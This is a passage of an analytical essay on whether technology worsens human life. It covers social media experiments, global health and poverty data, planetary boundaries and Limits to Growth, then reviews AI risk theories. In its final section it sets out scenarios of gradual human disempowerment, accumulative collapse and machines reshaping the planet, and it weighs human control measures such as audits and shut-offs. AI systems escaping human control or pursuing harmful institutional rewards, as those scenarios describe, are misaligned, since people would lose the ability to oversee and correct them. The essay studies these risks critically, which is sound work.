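where *u* is 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if she doesn't, and *s* is the share of her friends who use it. The constant *a* measures the harm from her own use, and *b* the harm from theirs. When an experimenter pays her to leave, her friends stay, so the experiment measures only *a*. If the whole group left, each member would gain *a* + *b*.

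Suppose *a* is −1 and *b* is 4. A girl who leaves alone loses a point, perhaps because she stops hearing about parties. If all her friends leave with her, each of them gains three points, perhaps because they start meeting in the park again. In an experiment on individuals, the platform would appear to be good for its users, although all of them would be better off without it.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted, on average, about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others at their college kept using it, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The students were predicting their preferences, though, and might have missed the platforms more than they expected.

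The political experiments have the same gap. If politicians and newspapers have learned to write angrier posts because the ranking rewards such posts, a chronological feed will contain them too. Milli and colleagues point out that neither their comparison nor the Meta study could detect such an effect. Over time, ranking also influences which accounts people follow, and so what their chronological feeds contain.

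The best evidence on whole groups comes from Facebook's early years. The company opened its site to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare colleges that had Facebook with those that didn't yet. They found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is slightly larger than the effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram in 2020, but differences in how the studies measured mental health could explain the gap. Ranking cannot have caused the harm, because Facebook had no news feed at the time.

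The appeal to collective effects therefore identifies a real weakness in the experiments, but it can also be used to dismiss any evidence against the claim. Critics of social media can count an experiment that finds harm in their favour, and dismiss one that finds none by saying that the harm is collective and the experiment could not have detected it. The model doesn't support this reasoning, because *b* could just as well be negative. For example, people who don't use Facebook may learn about local events from friends who do.

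Anyone who makes this reply should be able to say what would disprove it. Researchers could test it by paying every pupil in some randomly chosen schools to leave the platforms, and only a few scattered pupils in other schools. If *b* is large, wellbeing should improve much more among pupils in the first set of schools than among the scattered pupils. If it improves about equally, the collective harm is probably small, at least among schoolchildren and over the length of the experiment.

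Changes in the law provide a rougher test of collective harm. Australia has barred children under 16 from the main platforms since December 2025, and Meta's limits will apply to American teenagers all at once. Neither change has a randomly assigned comparison group, and many teenagers will find ways around the rules or move to other apps. But if collective harm explains most of the decline in teenage mental health, there should be a visible improvement in Australia relative to similar countries without a ban. People who favor this explanation should predict how large the improvement will be and by when.

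## Whether the overall record shows harm or improvement

More than one in five children born in 1950 died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today. Leaded petrol, fertiliser runoff and angry political posts all did damage in the years between, but on average people still came to live longer and in less poverty. So even if every case of harm is genuine, the claim that technology makes life worse may be badly overstated.

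### Current figures

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 46.4 years (1950) | 73.8 years (2026) |
| Deaths of children under five | About 13 million (1990) | 4.9 million (2024) |
| Share of people facing hunger | 8.6% (2022) | 7.8% (2025) |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | About 60% (1950) | About 10% (2026) |

Life expectancy has fallen sharply twice since 1950, according to UN estimates in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). The larger fall, of about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, came mainly from the famine in China, where officials under pressure to meet production targets exaggerated the harvest and the state then took grain that people needed to eat. The other came with Covid-19, and WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023. By 2023 life expectancy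 was within 0.1 years of its 2019 level, but healthy life expectancy, the years people can expect to live in good health, was still 0.4 years short, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026).

Roughly 645 million people went hungry in 2025, nearly 14 million fewer than the year before (UN News, 2026). The United Nations gives a range of 608 to 696 million, so the drop could easily be measurement error.

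Extreme poverty means living on less than $3 a day. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, warns that the early figures are uncertain, because few countries ran surveys in 1950 and researchers have to work backwards from economic growth. The $3 line is also very low. The World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025) reports that 3.7 billion people lived on less than $8.30 a day in 2025.

The gains have slowed. Child deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the pace of decline has dropped by over 60% since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). *Global Progress* (Mahler and Wadhwa, 2026) compares each country's progress with what was typical for countries at the same stage. If countries usually take ten years to cut poverty from 20% to 15%, a country that takes twenty is moving at half speed. By this measure, the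 world is developing more slowly than at any time in 75 years. Mahler and Wadhwa calculate that without the last decade's slowdown, 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor and life expectancy would be almost a year longer.

One UN count of people in poverty, which covers measures such as sanitation, schooling and cooking fuel, rose by 51.5 million in 2026. But The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) notes that only 13 of the 108 countries had new data, and that population growth explains much of the rise. In Angola and Zambia, for example, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose.

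Mahler and Wadhwa examined twenty further indicators and found that only university enrolment, mobile subscriptions and internet use are improving faster than before. The World Bank's *Poverty* lists weak growth, debt, the pandemic, conflict and severe weather as reasons why the others are not. Mahler found that 33 of the 43 countries not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or corruption. Most of these countries probably have too little technology rather than too much, although other countries' emissions cause some of the severe weather.

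### How much of the gain came from technology

These averages have an advantage over any list of inventions because they already include harm. Life expectancy reflects both early deaths from lead and the lives of children saved by vaccines. A rise of 27 years therefore means that everything that changed had, by then, added more years of life than it had taken away.

The averages don't show how much of the gain technology caused. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries with similar incomes in the 1930s and the 1960s, and found that people lived much longer in the later period. He concluded that rising income explained only 10–25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between those decades. He attributed the rest to changes that didn't depend on a country's income, such as vaccination, antibiotics and the control of malarial mosquitoes. Much of the mosquito control relied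 on DDT, which now appears on most lists of harmful inventions.

Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974 and accounted for 40% of the decline in infant mortality. These figures come from models, and such estimates can change a great deal. For example, David Cutler and Grant Miller calculated in 2005 that clean water technologies accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the data and found that water filtration had saved infants but had little effect on total deaths.

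A technological system includes the organisations that run it, so the lives saved by vaccines count among the benefits of technology, even though vaccines save nobody without nurses, roads and a government that pays for them. If critics count the conduct of oil refiners among the harms of leaded petrol, they should also count the work of nurses among the benefits of vaccines.

### Whether technology repairs its own damage

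The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages tend to lead to solutions. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more or invent a substitute. Simon thought these solutions usually left people better off than they would have been without the shortage.

The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people in richer countries care more about clean air and can afford it. Britain's emissions of sulphur dioxide, for example, have fallen by more than 95% since 1970. In *Not the End of the World* (2024), the data scientist Hannah Ritchie adds that no earlier society was fully sustainable, because sustainability means meeting the needs of people alive now as well as protecting those who come later. A society where nearly half of all children died was not meeting the needs of its own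 people, however little it polluted. Ritchie thinks people alive today could be the first to do both.

In IEP@Bocconi's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr says he thinks that correcting technology with better technology has usually worked. He accepts that inventions often "bite back" and that repairs are not automatic, since a polluter has no reason to pay for one until regulators or courts require it. The repair may also have side effects.

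Mokyr gives no count of successes and failures to support this, and two of his examples fit badly. He writes as if people learned only later that lead was toxic, but Henderson warned of the danger in 1925. Mokyr expects global damage to be harder to repair than local damage, yet governments acted on CFCs far sooner than they removed the last lead from petrol.

He notes that official growth figures leave out unpriced damage, which helps the critics. If output grows from 100 to 150 while unpriced damage grows from nothing to 20, the official growth rate is 50% but the real gain is 30%. Past productivity growth may therefore be smaller than economists think. The omission affects income figures much more than survival figures.

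### Harmful examples and recurring alarm

A list of harmful inventions can be accurate in every detail and still mislead. Suppose that people adopt 1,000 inventions. Each of 990 adds a day to the average life, and each of the other ten takes away 50 days. The total effect is

990 − 500 = +490 days,

but a book about the ten would leave readers with the opposite impression.

If 990 of 1,000 inventions each added one day of life and the other ten each took away 150, the total would be −510 days, even though 99% of the inventions were beneficial. A random sample of inventions could therefore mislead if it missed a few very harmful ones. Delayed harm creates another bias. A careful survey in 1970 would have counted CFCs among the successes because their damage to the ozone layer was not yet known.

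Critics of technology also have to explain why earlier alarms led to so little. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben called this pattern a "Sisyphean cycle". In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Later generations worried about television and then video games. In Orben's account, a new technology becomes popular among the young, adults grow alarmed, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory carried over from the last technology, so they start almost from scratch. Before they can agree, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

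This is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that the alarms were false, because in Orben's cycle researchers abandon the question without answering it. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They judged only four to be clear cases of regulating a risk that did not exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the matter.

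### Gains that may be borrowed

The main reply to the optimists is that people may have made their gains by running down the ecosystems they depend on. Suppose a man with £100,000 in savings and no income spends £3,000 in the first year and 5% more each year after that. His life improves every year for twenty years, but after spending nearly £7,600 in the twentieth, he has less than £1,000 left. His spending alone would not have shown that he was running out of money.

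The best-known attempt to assess the planet's stability is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. They chose nine processes that help keep the planet stable, such as the climate, fresh water and the flow of nitrogen. Scientists track each process with one or two quantities called control variables. They judge safety against the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady conditions in which people developed farming and cities. For each variable, they estimate the range over which the risk of large or irreversible change rises. The boundary is the lower-risk end of this range, and the other end marks high risk.

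The boundary for carbon dioxide in the air is 350 parts per million, and the high-risk line is 450. The level was about 280 before industrialisation and is now above 420. The choice of 350 depends partly on science and partly on how much risk people should accept, so someone who agreed with all the science could reasonably prefer 400.

The world has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists four of these in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics. Climate change is in that zone although carbon dioxide has not reached 450 parts per million, because the boundary's second measure,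 the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, has passed its high-risk line. Changes to land, fresh water and ocean acidity are in the zone of increasing risk. The ozone layer and fine particles in the air are still within their limits.

Scientists counted only three crossed boundaries in 2009. Some of the increase since then reflects real deterioration, but the first assessment had no figures for chemical pollution or airborne particles, and scientists have changed how they measure fresh water.

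### Criticism of the boundaries

Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued in 2012 that six of the nine planetary boundary processes have no known global threshold, so any limit on them is arbitrary. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues later examined more than 4,600 measurements of how ecosystems responded to environmental pressure, and rarely found a threshold. Rockström and colleagues have reasonably replied that a boundary marks rising risk and does not require a sudden tipping point. Crossing one therefore makes harm more likely but doesn't necessarily cause a sudden collapse. The lack of thresholds still isn't very comforting, because when damage grows steadily with pressure, no level of pressure is safe.

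Critics also object to global limits on local processes. Saving water in Canada doesn't help a dry river in Spain. A single limit on nitrogen could be too loose for Iowa and too strict for African farms whose soil has too little. In the 2026 assessment, for example, airborne particles are within the global limit but above the regional one in South Asia. The framework has included regional limits for some processes since 2015, which partly answers the criticism.

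The limit on synthetic chemicals is even less closely tied to harm. The 2023 assessment set it at zero releases of chemicals without adequate safety tests, so one untested but harmless product would breach it. The Holocene standard has a different weakness, which is that a stable planet is not enough for a good life. For most of those 11,700 years, perhaps half of all children died before they grew up.

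IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn* notes that crossing a boundary does not bring drastic change overnight. That seven boundaries have been crossed is reasonable evidence that people are taking large risks with things they need, but it doesn't show how much worse off anyone is or will be.

### The environmentalist's paradox

In 2005 the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed survey, examined 24 ecosystem services, which are benefits from nature such as wild fish, clean water and pest control. It reported that people were degrading or overusing 15 of them. Human wellbeing had risen over the same decades. Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues called this contrast the "environmentalist's paradox" in 2010 and considered four explanations.

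"Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox" (2010) considered and rejected the possibility that wellbeing had only seemed to rise because the usual measures missed what mattered. Health, schooling and income had improved in most places, and surveys of happiness did not show a general decline. Later evidence is more mixed. Gallup's worldwide surveys recorded more worry, stress and sadness during the 2010s, though people's ratings of their lives as a whole stayed roughly level. The possibility is therefore worth reconsidering for emotional life, but it would take a great deal of stress to outweigh the fall in child deaths.

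Another possible explanation is that food is important enough for its increase to outweigh the losses. Crops, livestock and farmed fish were among the few services that had increased, and food supply per person has risen substantially since 1961 even though the population has more than doubled. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues found this explanation plausible, and it probably accounts for much of the paradox up to now. But food production depends on some of the declining services. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a shortage of pollinating insects already causes about 427,000 deaths a year (range 86,000 to 691,000) by making fruit, vegetables and nuts scarcer.

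Technology may also have made people less dependent on nature. Farmers now get about three times as much grain from a hectare as they did in 1961, and cities can filter water that forests and wetlands once cleaned. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues thought this partly explained why human well-being has risen as ecosystems have degraded, but noted that people still use more of nature in total. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that economies often grow faster than their use of materials and energy, but seldom grow while that use falls.

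The collapse of India's vulture population shows that people still need ecosystems. In the 1990s Indian farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a cheap painkiller. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure, and their numbers fell from tens of millions to a few thousand. Carcasses then rotted near water supplies and fed growing packs of dogs, some of which carried rabies. Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan (2024) compared districts where vultures had been common with districts that had never suited them. They found that death rates rose by more than 4% in the districts that had lost their vultures, or roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005.

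The drug worked, and the farmers had no reason to expect the result. This case is better evidence than leaded petrol for the premise about faultless systems. Yet India's life expectancy rose throughout those years, so a national average can fail to show a very large harm.

The last explanation is a time lag, in which the damage has been done but has not yet affected people. Some lags certainly exist: a species may survive for decades after losing the habitat it needs to persist. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues could not tell how long the lags were or how much people would suffer. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported that 14 of the 18 kinds of benefit from nature it assessed had declined since 1970, so the pressure has continued.

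The recent slowdown in human development would be consistent with technology causing harm after a delay. Debt, war and a pandemic could also explain it, and nobody has separated these causes for the world as a whole. Unless the length of the delay is specified, no number of good years can disprove the idea of delayed harm.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 two of the best-known opponents in this dispute, Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, bet on what five metals would cost in 1990. Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, accepted Simon's bet and, with two colleagues, chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. By then the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, but the inflation-adjusted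 price of the metals had fallen by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The result of the bet between Simon and Ehrlich depended heavily on the decade. Metals were expensive in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and the cartel that supported the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Katherine Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century. The investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. But that end date favoured Ehrlich, since Chinese demand had just pushed prices very high. Over longer periods, many metals have become cheaper relative to wages.

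Even a fair sample of decades would not have tested the claim about technology, because Simon's mechanism depends on prices. Unlike metals, the ozone layer and most of the other things at risk have no price.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forest and the fish catch per person. Simon, who had predicted that human welfare would improve, refused. He compared the offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' speed. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won at least the bets on temperature and carbon dioxide. But Simon had a point, because human welfare has improved even as the environment has deteriorated, a pattern known as the environmentalist's paradox.

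### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, made a more ambitious forecast using a computer model, World3, in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another, often after long delays. In the standard run, industry uses up the easily available resources, a growing share of investment goes into extracting what is left, and output and population collapse during the twenty-first century. In a run with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead.

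Exponential growth explains why larger reserves help so little. If the man with savings had started with £200,000 instead of £100,000, his money would have lasted thirty years instead of twenty.

A group at the University of Sussex replied in 1973 that the model left out most technical progress. When they allowed steady improvement in finding resources and controlling pollution, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The results therefore depended on whether such progress could continue, which was the question in dispute.

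In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared several of the model's runs with real data. The data most closely matched the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the run with very rapid technical progress, in which output declines but does not collapse. The run in which people deliberately limit growth fitted worst. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues later adjusted the model to fit recent data, and it again produced growth followed by collapse.

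This record shows that the model described past growth reasonably well, but it is little evidence for the collapse, because the main runs hardly differ before about 2020. Data from the next twenty years will be a far better test. Nebel's result adds less than it seems to, because fitting the model to past data does not change its assumptions about the future.

### What would count for or against the middle version

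The middle version of the claim is that technological systems make human life worse on balance. The evidence is strongly against this for technology as a whole, judged by the survival and material needs of people up to now. The balance is much less clear if the judgment also includes loneliness, people not yet born or animals. For example, figures for human welfare exclude the more than 80 billion land animals that people now kill for food each year.

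The overall record also cannot show that any particular system is harmless. American life expectancy rose by more than ten years between 1925 and 1975, while refiners were adding lead to petrol. It would presumably have risen further without the lead.

Measuring wealth is one way to find out whether people are living on borrowed gains. Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review for the UK Treasury gives estimates for 1992 to 2014. Per person, produced capital (such as roads and machines) doubled, human capital (such as education and health) rose by about 13%, and natural capital fell by nearly 40%. Whether total wealth rose depends on how well the first two can replace the third. Suppose that the three made up 20%, 60% and 20% of wealth in 1992. If each can freely replace the others, wealth in 2014 relative to 1992 is a weighted sum:

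0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.13 + 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 1.20.

If replacing nature becomes harder as less of it remains, a weighted geometric mean is more suitable:

2^0.2 × 1.13^0.6 × 0.6^0.2 ≈ 1.12.

| How far other capital can replace nature | Change in total wealth |
|---|---|
| Freely | +20% |
| With increasing difficulty | +12% |
| Not at all | −40% |

The answer surely differs between parts of nature. A water treatment plant can do much of what a wetland does, but nobody can build a substitute for the climate. A single total of harm and improvement is therefore less useful than separate records for the things people need and cannot replace.

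A lasting fall in child survival or healthy life expectancy in countries at peace would support the middle version if investigators could trace it to damaged ecosystems. Falling harvests on farms that use as much fertiliser and water as before would also support it. Continued gains in health would count against it, particularly if total pressure on ecosystems fell at the same time, because people would then be depleting ecosystems less than before.

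Investigators would need better records to notice some of these changes. WHO reports that only about 12 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023 had a usable cause of death on record. Frank and Sudarshan estimated the deaths that followed the loss of India's vultures, but they published their estimate almost twenty years after those deaths occurred.

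## Whether AI could make the world unlivable for people

Anyone who makes the strong version of the claim has to explain how a technological system could keep running after destroying the people it depends on. AI is the main candidate because it might one day do the work of the people who now buy, build, govern and repair.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. It gives more weight to these institutions' dependence on human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them.

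Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, because people steer them and because they depend on human work and thought.
2. AI will be able to replace people in almost all of this work, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
3. An institution that no longer needs people will respond to them less, and people will have less power to steer it.
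4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The institutions influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one spreads to the rest.
6. People could eventually lose so much influence that they could no longer secure what they need to live.

The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for more than a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too.

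Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the harder ones too. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would then be slower than its rivals, as in Critch's story of the production web. The firm would also pay minimum wages and social security contributions that its rivals avoided by using software.

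For governments, the closest comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. AI could reduce governments' dependence on people further by replacing the police officers and soldiers whose obedience even a dictator now needs. Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them.

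Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one may only move the problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have money again, but it would come from a government that no longer depends on them, because AI companies fund it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people lose influence but still live well, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

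| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are well off but direct a shrinking share of spending | People cannot afford land, energy or food |
| Culture | Human art thrives in a niche, while AI produces most of what people see | AI systems spread ideas that harm people, faster than anyone can follow |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out most policy | The state treats people as a risk to manage |

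They compare the milder cultural outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern technology has helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

A simple calculation shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute. Suppose people now have an income of 100 and do all the spending. The economy then grows until total spending is 5,000, of which people control 200 and AI systems control the rest. People are twice as rich as before, at least in goods that factories can make in any quantity. But nobody can make more farmland. If AI systems spend a tenth of their income on land for data centres and power stations, and people spend everything they have on land for food, people get

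200/(200 + 480) ≈ 29%

of it. That could probably feed everyone on a mostly plant-based diet. If total spending reaches 20,000 and people still have 200, their share falls to

200/(200 + 1,980) ≈ 9%,

and many would starve, although their income never fell.

This result depends on who controls the money. If people own the AI companies and receive the profits, most of the 5,000 is theirs, and only those who own nothing face a shortage. A law that reserved farmland for food would also prevent the shortage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite its wealth. But few of those families went hungry, so the case illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

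The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, income from oil and minerals had not generally made governments less democratic, though other researchers find that it has done so since about 1980. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But oil states are only a partial test, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army.

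Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. Rich democracies spend heavily on them without needing their work. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to become pensioners themselves. Institutions can therefore keep serving people they don't need, at least while other people have reasons to want this.

If AI replaces nearly all human work, there are good reasons to expect people to lose influence, but there is much less support for the claim that they would then go extinct. Kulveit and colleagues argue only that extinction could plausibly follow, because the loss of influence would be global and permanent and because people need a lot of resources to live well. They also quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to their extinction. This is one researcher's judgement, and his earlier estimate was 10% or more.

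### Small harms before a collapse

Most writers on the dangers of AI have imagined a decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slower route, which she calls accumulative. It can be set out in four steps:

1. AI causes many harms that a society could survive one at a time.
2. These harms interact and make one another worse.
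3. Together they wear down the society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and recover.
4. Eventually a moderate shock causes a collapse from which people never recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals control networks of hacked household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China have split the world economy into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

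People do much of this damage deliberately. Criminals attack power grids, terrorists design pathogens, and propagandists spread fakes. The scenario is therefore a weak example of unintended harm. But society's growing fragility might still be unintended, and a solar storm could cut the power to the same weakened society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly. But global life expectancy was almost back to its pre-pandemic level by 2023, which shows that a connected world can also recover well.

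She also discusses the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that a realistic account of a complicated world has to be complicated too, and that investigators should look for early signs of instability. She accepts that researchers still need to build models of these interactions and check them against historical data. Until they do, the theory gives no estimate of how much damage a society could absorb.

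Even a complete collapse would fall short of the strong version of the claim, because the planet could still support human life. Survivors of Kasirzadeh's scenario might live in poverty and disorder for centuries. This can still count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, which she uses, because it includes a permanent decline in what humanity can achieve as well as extinction.

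### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence or resilience leads to further losses and nothing counteracts them. He thinks they describe people as passive, although people have often resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods.

English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly for protection against AI. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose jobs depend on the industry and people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. The outcome would vary by region, since Europe, China and the United States regulate technology in very different ways.

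He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will take over can prevent a takeover by frightening people into stopping AI development. Jedlička calls a large upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and points out that it could occur before the feared technology exists.

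A small model shows what correcting feedback would change. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points and AI-related harms remove 5 points a year. Without repair, it would be gone in 20 years. But suppose that each year people also repair a tenth of whatever has been lost. Once the loss reaches 50, repair equals new damage, and resilience stays at 50. Reinforcing feedback works against this, because a weakened society suffers more from the next harm. If *d* is the yearly damage, *r* the share of the loss that people repair each year, and *a* the share that reinforcing feedback adds, the loss levels off at

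*d*/(*r* − *a*).

If *d* = 5 and *r* = 0.10, the loss is 83 points when *a* is 0.04 and 100 points when *a* is 0.05, which leaves nothing. The disagreement is largely about whether *r* is well above *a*, and neither side has estimated *r* or *a*.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and they propose remedies such as taxes on AI income and limits on what AI systems may own. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely.

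The historical cases also come from societies that still needed the people who rebelled. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, but mill owners still needed workers and generals still needed soldiers. If machines replaced both, workers could no longer put pressure on employers by striking, and there would be no soldiers to refuse orders. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people's labor and military service are still needed, so the timing of a backlash matters at least as much as its strength.

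Jedlička concedes that governments may crush a revolt and end up stronger, societies that escaped earlier dangers may have been lucky, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anything interrupted them. Conflict doesn't guarantee safety, since a war over AI could do great harm. His criticism makes an uninterrupted loss of human power seem less likely, but it does not show that people would win.

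### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the premise that AI will soon replace people in most roles. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, which is usually the slowest step. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In dangerous fields, people have further reasons for caution. For example, one widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

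Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. They argue that engineers can use audits, restricted access, automatic shut-offs and many other methods to limit a machine without approving its every action. A company that uses AI it cannot control will often lose money, as some makers of self-driving cars did after accidents. They therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

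AI capabilities have advanced very quickly since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts one of Anthropic's models at 16 hours or more, compared with a few minutes for the best model of early 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how fast people adopt the technology, so this progress does not refute it.

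Figures on adoption fit their account fairly well. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a finding by Mert Demirer and colleagues that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

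Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. People also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

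Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't show that they will keep their influence in the end. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that could take decades, much as a factory could replace all its workers over thirty years. Continued supervision would be a stronger answer if the supervisors had real control, which a manager who approves a thousand decisions a day without understanding them does not.

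### Whether machines would change the planet to suit themselves

Loss of influence doesn't by itself explain why people would die. The systems theorist Forrest Landry developed a theory called substrate-needs convergence that attempts to explain why they would. The "substrate" is the physical material that a machine or a living thing is made of. The introductory page *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, in which machines mine, build, power and repair everything they need. It claims that nobody could make such a system compatible with biological life, even in principle.

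*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to these:

1. No system, however intelligent, can foresee all the effects of its actions, particularly if it keeps repairing and changing itself.
2. Some unforeseen changes will make parts of the system better at lasting, growing or copying themselves.
3. Selection will favour those parts, whatever goals the designers gave the system.
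4. No system can exercise enough control to prevent this indefinitely.
5. Machines need physical conditions that harm living things, and they will outcompete living things.
6. In the long run, machines will therefore destroy all biological life.

Machines could make the world unlivable for people without disliking them or planning to remove them. Suppose one type of robot happens to leak a solvent that kills plants. Roots and insects no longer damage its cables, so robots of this type last longer, and after some years there are more of them. Selection has favoured robots that poison the soil, even though nobody chose to poison it.

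The premise about unforeseen effects is reasonable, because sensors are imperfect and any model of the world has to leave things out. Selection is also a familiar process. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares the growing parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys, although a few escape and kill the patient.

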